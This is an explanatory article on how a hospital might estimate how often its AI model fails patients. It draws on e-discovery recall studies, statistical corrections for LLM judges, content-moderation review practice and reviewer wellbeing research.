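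Some conversations should reach a clinician whatever the judge decides. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested models that sort patients' messages by urgency and concluded that people should review every message labelled urgent or emergency, even if all the models agree. A person should also review messages on which the models disagree. Only low-risk messages on which they agree might eventually skip review, provided there are regular audits. The paper warns that its estimate of this workflow is a best case because it assumes that clinicians always get the referred cases right, although these are the ambiguous cases on which clinicians are most likely to disagree.

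## How can reviewers estimate the failures they have not read?

Lawyers have faced this problem for decades. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents on a given subject, and the other side must search its files and hand over what it finds. Under the federal rules, an incomplete answer counts as a failure to answer, and a judge can penalize it. Large companies have far more documents than anyone can read, so their lawyers need ways to estimate how many relevant ones a search has missed.

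### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested a search that lawyers were using to defend a large company. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about the number of conversations the hypothetical hospital has in a month. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals used IBM's STAIRS program to search for matching words. The lawyers read the results and asked for further searches until they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents, the share they said the defence needed.

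Blair and Maron then measured recall for 40 of the requests. They drew random samples from parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these without knowing that they came from outside their own search results. Average recall was 20%, which is a maximum because the researchers looked for missed documents in only part of the collection.

The lawyers misjudged their recall because they saw only the documents the search had found, and 79% of those were relevant. A clinician who reads only the conversations a judge has flagged, and finds that most are real failures, could easily make the same mistake.

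The search failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, but the people involved, who were perhaps to blame, tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. The researchers also found one device under five names, including "wire warp" and "Roman circle method", and stopped after a 40-hour week only because they ran out of time.

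Gerard Salton, a pioneer of text search, replied that broader searches would have found more relevant documents, but also more irrelevant ones. He was probably right, but the lawyers had no reason to broaden a search they thought was nearly complete. A language model would recognise many of these synonyms today, but people using one could still overestimate their recall.

### Software that learns from a lawyer's decisions

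In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents and software uses those labels to rank or classify the rest. One widely studied version is continuous active learning, which Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, refined so that it needs very little to begin. It works roughly like this:

1. A lawyer supplies a short description of the subject or a single relevant document.
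2. The software ranks the unread documents by how closely they match it.
3. The lawyer reads those at the top and marks each one relevant or not relevant.
4. The software learns which words are more common in the relevant documents and ranks the unread ones again.
5. The lawyer and the software repeat the last two steps until new batches contain hardly anything relevant.

A lawyer can train software to rank documents by relevance by labeling examples, without explaining what makes them relevant. After the lawyer labels a few emails about "the difficulty last Tuesday" as relevant, the software moves other emails with that phrase up the list. A clinician's labels could train a ranking of conversations in the same way, although any wrong labels would also affect the ranking.

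In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared software-assisted review with reading everything in a collection of 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Two teams used software to help them find documents on five topics, and people read an average of only 1.9% of the collection per topic. The researchers estimated how well a full manual review would have done from samples of the same collection that law students and professional reviewers had labelled.

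| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Technology-assisted review | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| Manual review | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The difference in precision was statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not. The comparison covers only two teams, and Cormack belonged to the one that handled four of the five topics. It therefore shows how well such software can perform when skilled people use it, but doesn't establish how well it usually performs.

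The manual reviewers' mistakes are more useful to a hospital than the averages. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected, and considered 65% of the rejections plain errors. One reviewer, looking for material about document destruction, had rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". Only 4% of the rejections were debatable. So a hospital would miss some failures even if clinicians read all 40,000 conversations.

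### How courts came to accept it

The US rules require a reasonable search in proportion to what is at stake, not a perfect one. They did not rule out software, although many lawyers believed it was safest to have a lawyer look at every document. In Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe (2012), Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, issued the first published opinion approving technology-assisted review, citing Grossman and Cormack's results. The plan he approved included checking a random sample of the documents that the software had discarded.

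By 2015, in Rio Tinto v. Vale, Peck treated it as settled that a party may use such software on its own documents. A year later, in Hyles v. New York City, he declined to force the city to use it, because the party that holds the documents normally chooses how to search them. Courts have not set a minimum level of recall for all searches.

### Language models in document review

With newer tools, a lawyer can describe in plain words what counts as relevant, and a language model labels every document. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the law firm Redgrave's test of one such tool, aiR, on 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert labelled a random 1,000 of the documents and found 73 relevant. The language model found 87.7% of those 73 (its recall), and a review with older software, called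 RAL, found 64.4%.

That comparison was unfair to the older software because the documents it selected counted as found only if contract lawyers also marked them relevant, while the language model's selections counted without a human check. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall using the same rule for both.

| | Language model (aiR) | Older software (RAL) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software decides alone | 88% | 97% |
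| Contract lawyers must also agree | 60% | 64% |

The older software's 97% required a lot of reading. Cormack and Grossman also report that one of their own methods, trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, did about as well as the language model. They have an obvious interest in that result, and the test covered only one case.

The contract lawyers lowered recall because they rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. The same could happen at the hospital. If a judge flags 90% of the failures and the clinicians wrongly dismiss a third of those, the hospital's list will include only 60% of its failures.

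### The elusion test

Blair and Maron's study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. A hospital can estimate recall roughly, and much more cheaply, with an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the unflagged conversations and count the failures the search missed.

Suppose the hospital's judge looks for every failure in the codebook and flags 2,400 of the month's 40,000 conversations. The clinicians read all 2,400 and confirm 1,247 failures. They then read a random 300 of the 37,600 conversations the judge did not flag and find failures in three.

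- Three out of 300 is 1%, and 1% of 37,600 is 376 missed failures.
- Adding the 1,247 confirmed failures gives an estimated total of 1,623.
- Recall is 1,247 out of 1,623, or about 77%.

This estimate is loose because it depends on only three conversations. The true failure rate in the unflagged pile could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%, which would mean between 78 and 1,088 missed failures and recall between 53% and 94%. If the clinicians read 1,200 unflagged conversations and found 12 failures, the range for recall would narrow to about 66% to 87%.

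Each failure in the sample of 300 represents about 125 in the whole set it was drawn from. If a tired clinician overlooks one, the hospital's estimate of the failures it missed falls by about 125. Having a second clinician read the sample is therefore worthwhile, even if nobody can read the flagged conversations twice.

The elusion rate can seem more reassuring than it should. Only about 1% of the unflagged conversations are failures, but they account for nearly a quarter of all failures. Even if the judge had flagged nothing, the elusion rate would be only about 4%. The hospital should convert the elusion rate into recall before deciding whether the judge is good enough.

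Reading 2,700 conversations would take the three clinicians four and a half months, so they can only do the full check occasionally. It would be quicker to read a random sample of the 2,400 flagged conversations, rather than all of them, and use it to estimate how many are real failures. The monthly reading queue also includes 100 random unflagged conversations, so the clinicians would have 300 after three months. They could pool these if neither the judge nor the assistant had changed.

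### Correcting the judge's flag rate

In some months the hospital may have nothing but the judge's flag rate, which includes false alarms and leaves out missed failures. If it knows the judge's recall and specificity from an earlier test, it can correct the rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges:

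failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

For a judge with a flag rate of 6%, recall of 80% and specificity of 97%, this gives

(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77 = 3.9%

The top of the fraction subtracts the 3% of conversations that the judge would flag even if none contained a failure. The bottom is the share of conversations with a failure that the judge flags (80%) minus the share of those without one that it flags (3%). The resulting rate of 3.9% is about 1,560 failures a month, close to the 1,623 from the elusion test.

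For this judge, the raw flag rate overstates the failure rate when fewer than about 13% of conversations contain a failure, and understates it when more do.

The formula treats recall and specificity as exact, but the hospital has only estimates. When failures are rare, a small error in specificity changes the result a lot. The table keeps the flag rate at 6% and recall at 80%.

| True specificity | Corrected failure rate |
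|---:|---:|
| 94% | 0% |
| 95% | 1.3% |
| 96% | 2.6% |
| 97% | 3.9% |
| 98% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 6.3% |

At a specificity of 94%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. Recall matters much less, because raising it from 70% to 90% lowers the corrected rate only from 4.5% to 3.4%.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for a range that allows for these uncertainties. If clinicians tested the judge on 50 failures and 200 failure-free conversations, the range around the 3.9% estimate would be almost zero to 6.6%. If they used 2,000 failure-free conversations instead of 200, the range would be 2.8% to 5.1%. Running the judge on another million conversations would hardly narrow the range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of conversations people have labelled.

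*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives an example of how uncertain a correction can be. An automatic scorer estimated the difference between two versions of a test at 11.3 percentage points, and the correction reduced it to 3.2. A language model that rated the same comparison separately estimated it at 7.0. The correction used only 48 labelled items for each version, which the paper describes as too few for a precise result.

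### Combining the judge with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many labels from a model with a few from people. The hospital starts with the judge's flag rate for all 40,000 conversations. Clinicians then read a random sample, and the hospital adjusts the overall rate by the difference between the judge's rate and theirs in that sample.

Suppose the judge flags 6% of all the conversations. In a random sample of 600, it flags 40 and the clinicians find 25 failures, so it overstates the failure rate by 15 in 600, or 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 6% gives an estimate of 3.5%. The clinicians' sample alone would have given 4.2%, but the sample happened to include more flagged conversations than average, and the method allows for this.

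The benefit depends on how good the judge is. With the error rates in this example and 600 random readings, the clinicians' count has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The margin widens to about 1.9 points if reviewers use the same 600 readings to estimate recall and specificity and then apply Rogan and Gladen's formula. Prediction-powered inference can reduce the margin to about 1.2 points, but only in a version that gives an imperfect judge less weight. A hospital that already reads a random sample every month may be better off reporting what its clinicians found.

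Rogan and Gladen's formula is more useful than prediction-powered inference when the labels come from a test set with extra failures. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can give biased results when the share of failures in the labelled conversations differs from the share in the rest. Rogan and Gladen's formula can correct for this difference, as long as the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. A new version of the assistant, or a winter increase in questions about flu, could change both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its diagnostic checks would not detect some mismatches between the labelled items and the rest.

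### When the sample contains no failures

Suppose the clinicians read 600 random conversations and find none in which the assistant encouraged self-harm. The true rate could still be as high as 0.5%. At that rate, each conversation has a 99.5% chance of being free of the failure, so the chance that all 600 are free of it is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is unlikely but possible.

If reviewers find no failures in a random sample of *n* conversations, they can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ *n*. This is called the rule of three.

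| Random conversations read, none with the failure | Highest plausible rate | Possible cases among 40,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |

The rule also applies to the elusion test. If the 300 unflagged conversations had contained no failures, the judge could still have missed up to 376. The rule holds only if the clinicians recognise the failure every time they see it, so the real limit is somewhat higher.

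Random reading will usually miss harms that are rare and severe. If the month's conversations include eight dangerous doses for children, a random sample of 600 has about an 11% chance of containing any of them, whereas a targeted search for conversations about children's medicines might find all eight.

But a search can miss cases for the same reason the paralegals' search did. A parent may write "my little one" or give only a weight, and never use the word "child" or name a medicine. The hospital could test its search by writing fifty such questions in different words and checking how many the search finds.

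The clinicians would also need to report the two results separately. Suppose they find eight dangerous doses through the search and none in a random 600 of the other 39,400 conversations. The sample can't rule out nearly 200 more cases. They may have good reason to think there are far fewer, since a dangerous dose is unlikely to turn up in a chat about parking, but that belief rests on their judgement about how the assistant works, not on the sample.

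### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Lawyers are now searching chatbot conversations as well as emails. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using the newspaper's articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations.

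In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, but eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she refused, finding the logs relevant and the privacy safeguards adequate. The conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs*.

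OpenAI (2025) objected to the order, arguing that the publishers themselves conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims. That is a serious argument about privacy, but anyone calculating how often ChatGPT copies articles also needs the conversations in which it did not. OpenAI complied after the district judge ruled on its appeal. It says it provides the logs under controls meant to stop the Times copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

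Public information about the review comes mainly from court briefs with many passages blacked out. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI said in its brief that its expert searched the 20 million conversations and found 24 (0.00012%) that reproduced text word for word. In the same brief, OpenAI put the figure from the experts for the Times and the Daily News at 0.00011%. PPC Land does not explain how the searches worked or mention anyone reading a random sample of the conversations.

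With 20 million conversations, even a rate this low is fairly precise, and chance alone would rarely move the count outside about 15 to 36. But the rate covers only word-for-word copying, because a search for exact wording misses close paraphrases, just as a search for "accident" misses an "unfortunate situation". Even at 0.00012%, the 1.4 billion conversations that the Times first wanted would contain about 1,700 cases.

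The two sides also dispute whether the logs are complete. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also claimed that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis, according to Darth Sahara's *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026). OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", as MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports.

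That request was still pending on 4 September 2026, when both sides asked the judge to decide central questions without a trial. He had not ruled on those motions by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

None of the formulas above can correct for conversations that are missing from the logs for reasons related to their content. If a hospital lets patients delete their chats, for example, those who received an upsetting answer may be the most likely to do so, and even a random sample of the remaining conversations would then understate how often the assistant upsets people.

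## What can content moderation teach about keeping reviews consistent?

If the hospital's failure rate rises from one month to the next, the assistant may have got worse, or the clinicians may have become stricter. Social media companies have had this problem with content moderation for years, because thousands of people decide which posts break their rules, and both the people and the rules keep changing.

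### From a public rule to an appeal

A platform publishes short rules, such as a ban on threats of violence. Its reviewers usually work from a longer internal guideline that covers cases the public rules leave open, such as jokes, song lyrics and news reports. Software and users flag posts, which go into a queue for review. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) compares this queue to triage in an emergency room, where the most critical cases come first. A post's severity and likely audience affect its place in the queue. A second reviewer rechecks a sample of decisions, and users can appeal.

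Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds an outside panel called the Oversight Board, which hears a few of the appeals against the company. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but does not have to follow its advice about changing the rules, according to the newspaper Dawn.

A case from 2022 shows how one post can change a guideline. Meta removed a post containing "marg bar Khamenei", an Iranian protest slogan against the country's supreme leader at the time. The slogan literally means "death to Khamenei", but protesters often use "marg bar" to mean "down with". The Board overturned the removal. The table compares this case with an invented one from the hospital.

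| Stage | The slogan | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | No calls for someone's death | Flag replies that miss a warning sign |
| Borderline item | "Marg bar Khamenei" | "This headache is killing me" |
| First decision | Remove the post | Flag the reply as missed urgency |
| Challenge | The user appeals | An engineer objects |
| Final decision | It is political protest, so restore it | It is a figure of speech, so drop the flag |
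| New guidance | Allow the slogan in Iranian protests | Add the phrase as a negative example, but keep "sudden, severe headache" as a warning sign |

According to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), Instagram posts containing the phrase later increased by 29%. Events in Iran could account for some of that rise, but a single appeal can affect many later decisions.

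The hospital has no obvious counterpart to the users who appeal moderators' decisions. Engineers may object when a clinician flags a good reply, but a bad reply that passes review will probably go unchallenged. A second clinician therefore needs to recheck a sample of both passed and flagged replies.

Clinical review also differs from moderation in ways that limit the comparison. Moderators usually judge a short item, often in 10 to 30 seconds, against a rule that the platform wrote and can change. Clinicians judge a long exchange against a standard of care that the hospital didn't invent. If the hospital's codebook understates the urgency of chest pain, reviewers could apply it consistently and still misjudge those conversations. Moderation is therefore a better guide to keeping reviewers consistent than to choosing the standard they apply.

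### What reversal rates measure

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions and requires platforms to publish figures. Those figures vary enormously.

The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that its blogging platform Tumblr reversed 43% in the first half of 2025, or 52% after excluding the 19% of appeals that were duplicates.

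Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) states that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platform. Some of these were default decisions, which the Centre made in the user's favour when a platform didn't send the content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) states that 59% of decisions went against the platform in cases where staff could see the content.

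None of these is the error rate for all moderation decisions. People are more likely to appeal when they think they can win, and many who could win never try. A reversal means only that a later reviewer disagreed with an earlier one. If the hospital's engineers contested 20 flags and the lead clinician overturned 12, that wouldn't mean 60% of the clinicians' flags were wrong.

Meta publishes something closer to an error rate. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision" at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. A few months earlier, its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had reported that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The two figures are compatible because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).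 Even if a tenth of those removals were wrong, they would be less than 0.1% of all content. A hospital could make its clinicians' false alarms look just as rare by dividing them by all 40,000 conversations instead of by the number the clinicians flagged.

Complaint counts are an even worse measure, because they depend on who complains and how easy complaining is. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 153 appeals from people who had reported content on Tumblr, of which 144 were invalid because they didn't challenge an earlier decision. At the hospital, a more prominent complaint button could double complaints without any change in the assistant, and a fall in complaints could mean that patients had given up on it. Most failures in the WildChat study drew no overt complaint.

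### Counting what people saw

Facebook used to draw attention to its proactive rate, the percentage of posts it acted on that it found before users reported them. For hate speech, this had passed 97% by 2021. But as Facebook (2021) acknowledged, the proactive rate doesn't show what the company missed. If Facebook removes 100 hateful posts, 97 of which it found itself, the rate is 97% whether ten other hateful posts remain or ten thousand.

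The company therefore prefers to measure prevalence, which in moderation means the share of all views that were of rule-breaking content. Reviewers label a sample of what people saw, whether or not anyone had reported it. Facebook (2019) compares this to testing air for pollution. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Pinterest estimates the same kind of figure every day, with a margin of error. In its example, 10 bad views in a sample of 100,000 give a prevalence of 0.01%.

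Usually only one patient sees a chatbot's reply, so a random sample of conversations measures roughly what patients saw. If the hospital instead sampled distinct answers, as Duke sampled distinct requests, wrong advice sent to 300 patients would count no more than wrong advice sent to one.

The number of people who saw a failure is a poor guide to its severity, though. If a hospital ranked failures by views alone, a reply that encouraged one patient to take an overdose would rank below a wrong car-park address that many people saw. The hospital should report the most serious failures separately, however few people saw them.

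### Has the assistant changed, or have the reviewers?

Measured prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the sample, so it can rise even when the content on a platform hasn't got worse. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to better reviewer training and changed review procedures, which affected labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives the same explanation for an earlier rise in violent content on Facebook.

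A hospital can avoid this confusion by relabelling some old conversations whenever it changes a rule or retrains its reviewers. Suppose clinicians found six failures in a random sample of 300 conversations last quarter and find nine in the same sample under the new definition. A rise of about half in this quarter's rate could then come from the definition alone. If the hospital wants one continuous series, it has to relabel the older samples too. Otherwise it should mark a break in the chart.

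Gradual changes are harder to notice because nobody announces them. The usual check is to mix in test items with agreed answers, without telling reviewers which they are. The hospital might keep 40 such conversations and add a few to each month's queue. If its clinicians flagged 20 of the 40 the first time and 26 the second, they have probably become stricter. The hospital would need to replace conversations that reviewers start to recognise, and include borderline ones, since almost everyone gets the easy ones right. Criteria drift can be an improvement, so when a reviewer disagrees with the agreed answer, the hospital should discuss both the answer and the reviewer's judgment.

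The best-documented example of training for long, difficult records comes from gun-violence research. *A multi-state evaluation of extreme risk protection orders* (Zeoli, Molocznik and colleagues, 2024) describes how 59 research assistants extracted 80 facts from each of more than 6,000 court files. The files were about people a court had been asked to bar from having guns, and many described suicide threats or violence.

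The assistants took online lessons, passed quizzes and coded two practice files. They then held two one-hour calibration sessions to compare and discuss how they had coded the same files. In Florida, two people coded every file until an assistant's agreement with colleagues reached 0.80, after which that assistant could work alone. In Washington State, everyone coded the same 10% of files. Weekly meetings, a group chat and a shared list of questions and answers helped spread each new ruling.

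This is a sensible model for a hospital, but Zeoli and colleagues didn't test it against a simpler one, and they couldn't measure whether teams in different states coded the same way. The Florida rule also checked people mainly at the start. If someone's coding drifted after they reached 0.80, it might have gone unnoticed, which is a good reason to keep double-reading a small sample for as long as the review lasts.

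### Language models as moderators

Platforms now use language models for much of this work. Hutchinson reports that AI already did half of Meta's content review in June (*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026). Meta says it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before the model takes over (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026).

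The results are disputed. Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that employees told the Guardian the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English. Both accounts could be true, because a model can do better on average and still fail on posts that depend on context. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested models on slurs that members of the targeted group sometimes use amicably among themselves. Agreement between the models and people, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so some models agreed with people no more than expected by chance.

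Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who lose their accounts by mistake can often appeal only to more AI, although Meta says that people make the final decision on these appeals. A hospital should have a clinician decide disputed cases, because a model that misread a conversation may well misread it again.

Models may be more useful for finding rules that need work. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares two models that applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. One model labelled a post "intolerance" because it targeted Christian beliefs, while the other labelled the same post "rude" because of its crude language. Both labels are reasonable, so the policy needs a rule for which one takes priority.

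*CoPE* (2025) turns this into a method. The researchers wrote a policy, had a language model reword it without changing its meaning, and read only the items whose labels differed between the two versions. The hospital could do this with its entry for missed urgency. If a conversation's label changes with the wording, the conversation probably falls in a gap in the definition, though the judge may just be unreliable.

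Disagreement between a model and a person can also expose human mistakes. Ranjit, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, tested this on US records of suicides, which trained staff label from investigators' reports. The researchers took six labels on which the model Llama 3 often disagreed with staff, such as whether the person had seemed depressed. An expert in suicide prevention then labelled 300 cases without seeing either answer. The expert found the staff's label inconsistent with the report 38% of the time when the model and staff had disagreed, compared with 13% when they had agreed.

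Reading the disagreements first is therefore efficient, but a hospital that read only those would miss many of the inconsistent labels. The model agreed with staff on roughly two-thirds of cases for labels like these. At that rate, about four in ten of the inconsistent labels would be among the cases where the model and staff agreed.

Ranjit and colleagues also had the model rewrite a codebook after an expert corrected its mistakes. Across 12 labels, agreement with staff was 80% with the rewritten codebooks and 75% with the official ones. Since some of the staff's labels were wrong, higher agreement with them doesn't prove the new definitions were better.

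### When the transcripts are about suicide

Reviewing distressing material can affect the reviewer. For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 moderators at one company, about 80% of its moderation staff. Almost a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The moderators were surveyed only once, so the study can't show that the content caused the difference.

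Text alone can be upsetting. *Secondary Trauma* quotes a researcher who read a woman's long history of abuse in police files, learned that she had died, and cried on the drive home. Clinicians are used to hard stories, but some transcripts may be close to their own experience. *Occupational exposure to suicide* summarises an Irish study in which 46.6% of mental health professionals had lost a patient to suicide.

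Distress isn't inevitable, however. In *Secondary distress in violence researchers*, Grundlingh, Knight and colleagues (2017) found that the average distress of 53 researchers in Uganda didn't rise over five weeks of interviewing people, mostly children, about violence.

Several popular protections have done poorly in tests:

- **Altering images.** Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, randomly assigned 309 people to see disturbing images in their original form, blurred or in grey. Mood and anxiety worsened about equally in all three groups. Letting people choose the format didn't help either.
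- **Softening text.** Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, hid the targets of hateful comments and toned down the language. The 80 participants liked the tool, but it didn't reduce their fatigue or negative emotion.
- **Group debriefing.** In the Ugandan study, researchers who discussed their experiences in three sessions did no better than colleagues who watched light-hearted films.

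The first two studies used short simulations, mostly or entirely without professional moderators, so they can't rule out a benefit over months of work. Even if there is one, softening would be a bad idea for transcripts about suicide, because participants who saw the altered comments judged them less severe, and a clinician needs the patient's exact words to judge the risk.

Evidence on longer programmes is weak. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) studied 311 moderators whose employer, TaskUs, offered them regular resilience training. Secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering) didn't rise significantly, but burnout got slightly worse. TaskUs employed the researchers, the study had no comparison group, and only 131 people had results at the last stage.

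Support from the employer looks more promising. The Ugandan researchers who felt well supported by their organisation were much less likely to be distressed at the end. In the moderator survey, people who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but no less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure. These are correlations, and distress may make people trust their employer less, but a hospital has little to lose by offering support that is kept confidential from reviewers' managers.

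The protections Zeoli and colleagues used would also cost a hospital little, though nobody measured their effect. Any assistant could hand back a file without giving a reason, or switch to other work for a while. Team leaders often opened meetings by saying which cases they had found hard, and a social worker was on call.

It makes sense for the hospital's three clinicians to share out the conversations about suicide so that nobody reads them every day. Labelling these conversations in the queue would let the clinicians choose when to open one. Unlike most research assistants reading old court files, they also need a quick way to get help to a patient who may still be in danger.

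Some hospitals may also ask clinicians to test the assistant by posing as suicidal patients. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) argues that playing a role in a harmful exchange carries risks that reading one doesn't, including guilt about the responses the tester elicited. Clinicians who do this testing should be able to refuse particular roles, just as Zeoli and colleagues' assistants could hand back a file.
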